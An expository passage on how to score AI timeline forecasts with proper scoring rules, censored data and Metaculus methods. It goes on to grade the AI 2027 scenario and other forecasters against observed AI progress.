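Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 32% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, like the invented forecaster from earlier, and another gives it 5%. Scorers mostly use one of two rules, which can both take the form of penalties, so that lower is better. If *p* is the probability a forecaster gave to arrival by the deadline, the rules are:

- The Brier score is (1 − *p*)² if the milestone arrives in time and *p*² if it doesn't.
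- The logarithmic score is −ln *p* if the milestone arrives in time and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't.

| Rule | Outcome by the end of 2027 | Penalty at 32% | Penalty at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | No arrival | 0.102 | 0.0025 |
| Brier | Arrival | 0.462 | 0.903 |
| Logarithmic | No arrival | 0.386 | 0.051 |
| Logarithmic | Arrival | 1.139 | 2.996 |

Under both rules, the 5% forecaster scores better if 2027 ends without the milestone, and the 32% forecaster scores better, by a wider margin, if it arrives. On the logarithmic score, the 5% forecaster is ahead by about 0.33 in the first case and behind by about 1.86 in the second.

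Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, the expected penalty is

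*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster's report has no effect on the last term, and the squared difference is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes the probability is 32% therefore expects a penalty of about 0.22 for reporting 32% and about 0.29 for reporting 5%. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its expected penalty changes with *p* at the rate (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the penalty falls until *p* reaches *q* and then rises.

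Some natural-looking scoring rules reward dishonesty. One such rule awards points equal to the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses the example of a die roll. A forecaster who gives a six its true probability of 17% averages 0.72 points, while one who claims 5% averages 0.80. Under this rule, a forecaster who believed there was a 32% chance of AGI by some date would expect the highest score from announcing 0%.

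The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasters who are nearly certain. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another 0.1%, their Brier penalties are almost equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. Metaculus wants to measure forecasts of unlikely but important events, so it prefers the logarithmic score. The logarithmic penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is infinite, so the site accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

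Two proper scoring rules can also rank two imperfect forecasts differently. If the true chance of arrival by the end of 2027 were 17%, a forecast of 5% would have the better expected Brier score, but a forecast of 32% would have the better expected logarithmic score. A critic who chose the rule after seeing the result could therefore sometimes determine which forecaster scored better.

Both rules need a single probability. The revised AI 2027 model gave a superhuman coder about a 25–40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A forecast of 25% would receive a logarithmic penalty of 0.29 if the coder doesn't arrive by then and 1.39 if it does. For a forecast of 40%, the penalties would be 0.51 and 0.92. A forecaster who publishes only a range can later choose whichever end scores better.

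### Every deadline at once

A single deadline tests only one point on the curve. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, tests all of them. The scorer picks a cutoff date, finds the Brier penalty for "arrival by this date", repeats this for every possible cutoff and adds up the results. If *F*(*t*) is the forecast probability of arrival by time *t*, each cutoff before the actual arrival adds a penalty of *F*(*t*)², and each cutoff after it adds (1 − *F*(*t*))². Because the sum runs continuously over time, it is an integral:

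CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − 1[arrived by *t*])² d*t*,

where the bracketed term is 1 if the milestone has arrived by *t* and 0 otherwise.

The score is a penalty measured in years. If a forecaster is certain of one exact date, the penalty is the number of years by which that date was wrong. Spreading probability over several dates lowers the penalty for a miss but raises it for a forecaster who would have been exactly right.

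To compare full distributions, suppose the 5% forecaster also uses a lognormal curve with a sigma of 0.8, but with a median of 10.25 years from April 2025, which is mid-2035. The 32% forecaster's median is early 2029. The two are then an early and a late forecaster of the same milestone, and their scores depend on when it arrives:

| Arrival | Rule | Early forecaster | Late forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
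| End of 2027 | CRPS | 1.0 years | 5.4 years |
| End of 2027 | Logarithmic | 1.82 | 3.06 |
| End of 2035 | CRPS | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| End of 2035 | Logarithmic | 3.83 | 3.07 |

Because the probability of arrival at any exact instant is zero, the logarithmic score uses the height of the density curve at the arrival date instead. The penalty is −ln *f*(*t*), where *f* is the density and *t* is the arrival date.

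The logarithmic score uses only the height of the curve at the date the milestone arrives, so it gives no credit for being close. Suppose one forecaster is almost certain of March 2027 and another of March 2060, and their curves are equally low in June 2027. If the milestone arrives that month, they get the same logarithmic score, but the first gets a much better CRPS. When Metaculus surveyed its users about scoring, many found it odd to ignore closeness, but others disliked how scores like the CRPS treat forecasts with two peaks. Overall, users were fairly split, and Metaculus kept the logarithmic score.

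The CRPS can also be infinite when a forecaster gives some probability to the milestone never arriving. If that probability is 10% and the milestone does arrive, every later cutoff adds at least 0.01, so the total grows without limit. A scorer can avoid this by stopping the sum at a fixed date, such as the end of 2050. The logarithmic score does not have this problem because "never" can have its own probability, although nobody could ever confirm that outcome.

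### Scoring before the milestone arrives

When a milestone hasn't arrived by the time a forecast is scored, the scorer knows only a lower limit on the wait. At the end of 2027, for example, a scorer may know only that the wait since April 2025 has been longer than 2.75 years. Statisticians call such a record censored. Medical researchers often have censored records too, because they have to stop a study while some patients are still alive and can't know how much longer those patients will live.

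The logarithmic score extends to this case. If the milestone has arrived, the penalty is −ln *f*(*t*), as before. If it hasn't, the penalty is −ln(1 − *F*(*c*)), where *c* is the scoring date and 1 − *F*(*c*) is the probability the forecaster gave to arrival after *c*. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that this censored score is proper if the scoring date is independent of the arrival date after accounting for known differences between cases.

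The CRPS is easier to get wrong. One published version adds up penalties only until the scoring date if the milestone hasn't arrived, but continues to infinity if it has. Under this rule, giving probability to dates after the scoring date adds a penalty if the milestone arrives by then and has no effect if it doesn't. Rindt and colleagues show that the best strategy is therefore to claim that arrival by the scoring date is certain. In an example they built to exploit the flaw, a false distribution received a penalty of 1.65, while the true one received 3.88.

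The solution is to stop the sum at the scoring date in both cases. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, derive this from the general principle that a forecast should be censored in the same way as the outcome before it is scored. All the probability after the scoring date is grouped into a single "later" category. The partial score is proper because it is a sum of Brier scores, one for each cutoff before the scoring date, and forecasters optimise the expected value of every one by reporting their true probabilities.

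If someone scores the early and late forecasters at the end of 2027, the results are:

| Outcome at the end of 2027 | Rule | Early forecaster | Late forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet arrived | Censored logarithmic | 0.386 | 0.051 |
| Not yet arrived | Partial CRPS | 0.065 years | 0.001 years |
| Arrived in mid-2027 | Censored logarithmic | 1.77 | 3.30 |
| Arrived in mid-2027 | Partial CRPS | 0.29 years | 0.46 years |

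If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the censored logarithmic scores are the same as those for the single question of whether it would arrive by then. The rest of the curve affects the logarithmic score only once the milestone has arrived.

Choosing the scoring date in advance makes it independent of the arrival date. That independence is lost if a critic waits for a disappointing month in AI before publishing scores, or if a supporter waits for a breakthrough. A war that stopped chip production could also remove it, by both delaying the milestone and ending the effort to track it. Jonkers and colleagues warn that the resulting error generally can't be detected from the recorded outcomes alone.

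Pooling forecasts with different scoring dates creates another problem. A common version of the Brier score gives some resolved cases extra weight to stand in for the censored ones. Rindt and colleagues show that a wrong distribution can score better than the right one if some kinds of case are censored sooner than others and the weights don't account for this. This could happen when pooling questions about robots with questions about coding if the robot questions had shorter deadlines.

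Filling in the missing date with a forecast is also a mistake. Jonkers and colleagues simulated four patterns of censoring, and their own scores always ranked the true distribution first. Rival scores that took their corrections from the forecast being tested sometimes ranked the true distribution second, or last of five. Newspapers do something similar when they judge a forecaster's old date by the same person's new one, which may be better informed but is still a forecast.

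No scoring rule can test the part of a forecast that lies beyond the scoring date. Suppose a third forecaster agrees with the early forecaster about every date up to the end of 2027, but thinks the milestone will never arrive if it hasn't by then. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the two get identical scores, even though the early forecaster still expects it within a few years.

### The early lead of late forecasters

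Until a milestone arrives, each of these penalties depends only on how much probability a forecaster gave to dates that have already passed. The lower that probability, the smaller the penalty, so a forecaster who said "never" has a perfect score of zero. The late forecaster's lead over the early one on the censored logarithmic score grows each year that the milestone fails to arrive, from 0.15 at the end of 2026 to 0.33 at the end of 2027, 0.86 at the end of 2030 and 1.48 at the end of 2035.

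This doesn't mean the rule is unfair, because under a proper rule each forecaster expects to win according to their own probabilities. The early forecaster thought there was an 85% chance of being behind at the end of 2026 and a 68% chance of being behind a year later, but would gain a lot from an early arrival. By the early forecaster's probabilities, the bet on the end of 2027 gives them an average gain of 0.37 over the late forecaster. By the late forecaster's probabilities, it gives the early forecaster an average loss of 0.22.

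The late forecaster finishes with the better logarithmic score only if the milestone arrives after the two density curves cross, 6.4 years after April 2025, in late August 2031. An earlier arrival immediately puts the early forecaster ahead, even after trailing for six years.

An early lead is therefore limited evidence. It shows that the late forecaster was right to give little probability to the dates that have passed, and the size of the lead measures how much it should change an observer's confidence in the two forecasters. It can't show that the late forecaster's median of 2035 is accurate, because forecasters with medians of 2035 and 2095 could both have given 5% to arrival by the end of 2027.

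### Judging only the cases that make the news

People tend to judge forecasters after a dramatic event, by whether they predicted it, and rarely on a date chosen in advance. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public. Italian courts later acquitted the scientists. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to introduce a general problem. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict catastrophe every time.

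They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes that were partly predictable. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and always gave the right distribution. An "extremist" had the same knowledge but shifted every forecast upwards by two and a half standard deviations. Over all the outcomes, the perfect forecaster averaged a CRPS of 0.46 and the extremist 2.05. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist scored better, with 0.79 against 0.96. The ranking also reversed under the logarithmic score. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, which is clearly not the case for AI timelines.

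For a single deadline, the size of the temptation is easy to calculate. Suppose the public gives a forecast weight *a* if the event happens and weight *b* if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* then gets the best expected Brier or logarithmic score by reporting

*p* = *aq* / (*aq* + *b*(1 − *q*)).

With equal weights, the best announcement is *q*. If people remember every hit but only a quarter of misses, someone who believes 32% scores best by announcing 65%. If they check only hits, the best announcement is 100%. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same incentive, in which a false alarm has no consequences for the forecaster if nobody evaluates it, while a correct one benefits them greatly.

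If AGI arrives in 2027, reporters will look for people who predicted it, and someone who has said "within two years" every year since 2015 will look as good as someone who first said it in 2025. If people revisited AI 2027 only because 2027 had passed without AGI, they would introduce the opposite bias by selecting forecasts that failed, which would reward anyone who always says "not yet".

A list of resolved date questions has the same problem, because a question whose milestone is late is still open and so isn't on the list. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), a Metaculus question about a programming contest, had a community date of November 2025 and resolved as February 2025. On *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (Metaculus, 2024), which is about a set of abstract puzzles, the median of four forecasters was July 2026, but the question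 resolved as December 2024. These results suggest that forecasters expect AI progress too late, which fits Todd's finding about the past 18 months, but the sample leans that way in any case.

### Giving more weight to the dates that matter

A government might reasonably care more about whether forecasters are right about the next three years than about the 2050s. It can't simply score the early arrivals and ignore the rest, since that would bring back the dilemma. The remedy that Lerch and colleagues test attaches the weights to cutoff dates instead of outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies each cutoff's Brier penalty by a weight *w*(*t*), chosen in advance, before adding them up:

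∫ *w*(*t*) (*F*(*t*) − 1[arrived by *t*])² d*t*.

The government gives a weight of 1 to every cutoff up to the end of 2029 and 0 to later ones, so it scores every forecaster on the same deadlines whether or not the milestone arrives. A forecaster who exaggerated the chance of early arrival gets a worse score if the milestone hasn't arrived by then. The partial CRPS is a special case of this rule, with a weight of 1 up to the scoring date.

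In the simulation, a weighted score that counted only high thresholds again ranked the perfect forecaster ahead of the extremist, at 0.018 against 0.575 (lower is better). But a third forecaster, who knew only the long-run average pattern, scored 0.019. Focusing on rare outcomes leaves less evidence for telling good forecasts from mediocre ones. Lerch and colleagues also found that the ordinary logarithmic score was often better at detecting which of two forecasts was right, even when the user cared mainly about extremes. A weighted score suits a user with a particular decision to make, but it isn't necessarily the best test of skill.

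### How Metaculus scores a date question

On Metaculus, forecasters draw a density curve over a range of dates. The site scores the curve by the logarithm of its height at the date when the event happens, and higher scores are better. The site adds a thin, flat layer of probability density to every curve so that nobody gets an extremely bad score for a surprise. If the event happens before or after the range, the site instead scores the probability that the forecaster gave to dates beyond that end of the range.

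Metaculus then reports two scores. The Baseline score compares the forecast with a flat curve over the whole range, and the Peer score compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question. The Peer score is more useful for judging skill, since some questions are much easier than others.

Forecasters can update at any time, and Metaculus averages their scores over the period each forecast stood. If Kokotajlo had entered all his AGI forecasts since 2025 there, the earliest would still count for the months before he replaced it. This is a sensible way to treat revisions, because changing a forecast neither erases the old one nor counts as an admission of failure. However, the averaged score partly measures how closely someone follows the news. Metaculus also calculates "spot" scores, which use only the forecast standing at one chosen moment. These are more useful to a reader judging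 a forecast published once, in April 2025.

Averaging scores over time can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs when a question can end early. Metaculus gives the example "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can resolve yes at any time but no only at the end. Suppose a question runs for two years and the event, if it happens, will happen after exactly one. If Metaculus averaged only over the time before the question resolved, a first-year forecast would make up the whole average after a yes but only half of it after a no. By the formula for unequal weights, someone who believed the probability was 32% would then get the best expected score by reporting 48%. Metaculus prevents this by assigning a score of zero to the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date.

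This rule keeps forecasters honest but can produce misleading scores. The puzzle question was open for 149 days and had been due to close at the end of 2199. The community's Baseline score was 0.4, out of a maximum of about 183. But the question was open for only about 0.23% of its planned life, so the average score while it was open must have been around 170. That average makes the forecast look more accurate than it was. Its median was a year and a half late, and it scored well because it was compared with a flat distribution stretching to 2199.

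Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) will have the same problem, since it is due to close in 2200. In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters' median date was September 2027. If the question resolves then, about 96% of its planned life will count as zero.

A score on one question is little evidence of skill, even with a perfect scoring rule. When Metaculus tried ranking people by their average Peer score, the top places went to people who had answered fewer than five questions and been lucky. If someone has answered fewer than 40 questions, the site now adds imaginary ones with a score of zero to bring the total to 40. A person known for a single AGI forecast would have 39 imaginary questions, which is a good reason to test forecasters on intermediate predictions as well.

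### When people disagree about whether it has happened

Applying any scoring rule requires knowing whether and when the milestone arrived. This can be unclear even when the terms are much easier to define than AGI. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet that, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for less than $100. Near the deadline, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "sell" or even "restaurant", and the two sides had to appoint an arbiter.

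Metaculus made its question about weakly general AI more concrete by listing tests. According to Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an earlier version of the question, a single system had to:

- pass a Turing test, by convincing judges in conversation that it is human, at the standard of a named contest
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to
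- match a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The developers could settle the question with a credible statement that their system passed these tests, without a demonstration. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author would vote. This makes a decision possible but gives the developers and the author a lot of power. The tests are also a poor substitute for general intelligence, since a company could have an AI that transforms its research without ever testing it on an old video game.

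A precisely worded question can also differ from the event that people have in mind. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher's announcement in July 2025 that one of the company's models had reached gold-medal level. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was still open the following month because it requires an open-source AI. Someone who had forecast "AI wins gold in 2025" could have been right about the announced result but still wrong on the Metaculus question.

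Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover them. It scores neither kind, which is fair to people who read the wording differently, but can distort forecasts if one answer is more likely than the other to cause a dispute. For example, AGI's arrival could be hard to recognise, while its absence might be obvious. Suppose half of all possible arrivals would be too disputed to score, but every non-arrival would count. Arrivals would then have half the weight of non-arrivals, and a forecaster who thinks AGI has a 32% chance of arriving would get the best expected score by reporting 19%.

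For its most important questions, Metaculus reduces this risk by naming a person or panel in advance to decide the answer. Their decision may be debatable, but forecasters can't avoid a score by prolonging the argument. A scorer can also calculate the results for the earliest and latest defensible arrival dates. If some people say the invented milestone arrived in March 2028 and others say early 2030, the early forecaster scores better on either date, under both the logarithmic score and the CRPS. The scorer would need to settle the dispute only if the ranking changed between the earliest and latest dates.

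## What can be graded before the predicted event arrives?

AI 2027 makes many predictions about 2025 and 2026 that people can already check. So far, AI has progressed somewhat more slowly than in the scenario but faster than most other forecasters expected. This record is a good reason to take the authors' forecasts for the next year seriously. It is weaker evidence for their AGI dates, because accuracy on short-range questions has so far done little to show whose long-range views are right.

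### Measuring the pace of the story

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast real events were moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario. For each prediction, they found the point in the scenario that matched the latest real figure. They then divided the time the scenario takes to reach that point by the time that had actually passed. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are taking twice as long.

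OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and reached $500 billion in October. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025. The increase took six months instead of two, so the real pace was about 33% of the scenario's. Lifland later gave the authors' own figure as 44%, in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. The difference probably comes from the exact dates used, since a few weeks change the result a lot over such a short period.

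Other measures gave very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of the predicted one. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, although Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no company had done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

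Overall, the authors put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, automating coding would take 32 months, until December 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

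A note added in July 2026 raised the estimate of the pace to about 75%, based on a preliminary look at newer data. The next month, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%. Kokotajlo counted the 75% figure as a reason to expect the Automated Coder earlier, but only by one month.

### How the choice of measures changes the result

Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by grouping their predictions into categories, such as computing power, and averaging across the categories. Variants of this method gave 58–66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a higher figure. The table shows when full coding automation would arrive at each pace, before any adjustment for slower growth.

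| Method | Pace | Full coding automation |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 |
| Categories, headline figure | 65% | December 2027 |
| Individual predictions, mean | 75% | August 2027 |
| Individual predictions, median | 84% | May 2027 |

The choice of average moves the date by almost a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the categories because 7 of the 15 predictions are about computing power. They are less sure about what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power there will be.

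An older forecast supports their choice. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of the "biological anchors" forecast that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. Cotra predicted spending and the price of computing power quite well, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when they improved by 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the second by 243. Someone who graded Cotra only on computing power would have rated the forecast highly even though it was badly wrong about algorithms.

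The result also depends on which predictions are graded. The August update left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 computing predictions because they were old. This removed the poor SWE-bench result and some computing results that were mostly on schedule. Part of the rise from 65% to 70–90% may therefore reflect the changed list rather than faster progress.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The result for this measure depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The real trend ran at 66% of the pace predicted by the wrongly drawn curve that the authors shared in 2025, and at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. A strict grader would use the 66%, because readers saw that curve. But the model was also public in April 2025, so the authors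 did not invent the more favorable comparison afterwards, even if they picked the particular run later.

The lowest figure was 17%, for the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. Second Thoughts took this to mean that the speed-up was only 17% as large as predicted, and argued that the speed-up was the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied that it had grown at about the expected rate, but from a lower starting point than the forecasters had assumed. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their original estimate for the beginning of the story, so by this method almost none of the predicted increase had happened. Lifland described the same figure as progress being 17% slower than predicted, which would mean 83% of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project says its original starting estimate was too high partly because METR had not yet published its study in which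 AI tools slowed programmers down.

Progress relative to a scenario can also change quickly. Within a few months of the February grading, Lifland thought valuation was about on trend, because trading in private shares had put the leading companies near the $1 trillion that the scenario gives for April 2026. Revenue has moved further ahead. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, when the scenario's leading company earns $38 billion. Even the speed-up of AI research, which scored worst in February, was ahead of the scenario by November if METR's figures for Anthropic are right.

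### The authors as their own graders

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, so they chose which predictions to include, how to settle unclear results and which average to use as the headline figure. Their choice of average did not favour them, since averaging individual predictions would have given a better figure. They also published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and result, so anyone can redo the calculation.

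They were more lenient in August. Their worst result was for public salience, or how important the public thinks AI is. They wondered whether they should have chosen another measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than the survey they had used indicated. They may be right, but forecasters who replace a measure after a bad result tend to improve their own grades.

The qualitative predictions leave even more room for judgement. The authors thought most of those for 2025 were on pace. For example, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, and few people used them. One passage, on how a company trains its AI to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it, so it isn't evidence of their skill. They overestimated the leading company's lead. In the story it is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they put the real lead among US companies at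 zero to two months. In August they added that the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, which it does in the story by mid-2026.

Outsiders have checked some of the same predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a reader's review written six months after the scenario's release, found that AI did not pass the computer-use score projected for August 2025 until 3 October. That delay is consistent with progress at somewhat below 100% of the scenario's pace. Some claims cannot be graded yet. A commenter on the February post pointed out that nobody can check whether an AI has the goals its developers intended until something goes wrong.

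### How other forecasters did

The authors' record looks better when compared with other people's. In the AI 2025 survey, run by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Most heard about the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents as fairly junior and unusually worried about AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

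| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, basic computer tasks | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30 billion |
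| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Four other questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The fourth question, about persuasion, could not be graded because OpenAI dropped the category.

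These forecasters did well on benchmarks and badly on revenue, but the near-perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3's score of 24% was already above the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and later ones were about 10 points too high.

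Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Roughly three-quarters of these ranges did, close to the 80% that good calibration would produce, though only 58% of the revenue ranges did. But all the ranges are about the same seven results, so one surprising result makes many of them wrong at once.

The direction of the errors also varies. Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. Forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes instead underestimated benchmarks and overestimated computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

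The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered a longer period. In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had resolved. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

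| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Results on other subjects weaken this reason to trust experts over superforecasters about AI. Experts also expected faster progress in green technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts may expect technology in general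 to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the LEAP panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Most of its forecasts are for later years, but Todd, a panel member, has compared some of them with what happened. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. In the institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), both experts and superforecasters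 on the panel expect AI to have a greater impact than they did nine months earlier.

Three of Todd's five formal forecasts for LEAP were within the stated ranges or on course to be, and two were far too low. For example, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Todd gives two reasons for the errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise, since going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

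AI progress in mathematics surprised most forecasters. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open math problem in about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of a solution to a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026).

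Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the least accurate, AI researchers as better but still expecting progress to be too slow, and company leaders as slightly too optimistic. This ranking is rough, because the groups answered different questions about different periods and Todd did not score them all by one rule. Todd also says that developments company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. By Lifland and Kokotajlo's method, progress was therefore 33–100% as fast as the leaders expected. That could be a much worse result than that of AI 2027, which Todd calls one of the most accurate forecasts. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or national output by now.

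These errors may be weaker evidence than they seem. Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting researchers see them as one big mistake, since different AI abilities tend to improve together. If so, forecasters who underestimated the pace of progress from 2022 to 2026 might not do so in future. Other researchers think the usual method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past, works badly for AI. The evidence so far doesn't show which view is right, and the answer greatly affects how much today's forecasts should be corrected.

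### From next year's benchmarks to AGI

Sarma and colleagues doubt that skill on short, precise questions carries over to forecasting AGI, and the 2022 tournament gives some support for this. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters might still be right about the long run, but they held no consistent position on it, so knowing who they are doesn't help much.

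The AI 2025 survey had a similar result. People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 scored about as well on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). People can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about AGI if they disagree about what the benchmarks measure. Epoch AI says what benchmarks measure is a crucial point of disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that AGI is decades away.

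Suppose a reader thinks AGI is as likely to arrive before 2032 as after, and that benchmark progress as fast as 2025's had a 60% chance of happening if AGI arrives before 2032 and a 45% chance if it doesn't (these figures are invented). Seeing that progress should raise the reader's probability of AGI before 2032 from 50% to 57%. Only a reader who thought such progress very unlikely if AGI comes later should change their estimate by much.

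In the discussion on Second Thoughts, one commenter split AI 2027 into two stories. In the first, AI improves fairly normally until early 2027. In the second, it quickly takes over most office work. The commenter argued that the first could come true without the second. The blog's author thinks people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who expect something slower will make much the same predictions until AGI is close. Lifland disagrees and expects plenty of evidence before then, though he worries that people won't update on it.

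The grading is more useful for ruling out dates. If the pace had been 20%, full coding automation would not have arrived until 2034, which would have ruled out the scenario's date. A pace of 65–90% leaves 2027 possible without making it likely. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether AI would start improving itself rapidly in 2027.

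Researchers know little about how accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skill can therefore partly make up for a longer time horizon, but 300 days is short for an AI timeline. AI 2027 looked 33 months ahead, and Ord's median is 12 years away.

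In the 2022 tournament, which tested forecasts up to about three years ahead, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot but still did not clearly beat extending the trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules, so the results are weaker evidence about a fast-moving field. For longer periods, Astral Codex Ten cites one study of 25-year forecasts as the only encouraging evidence.

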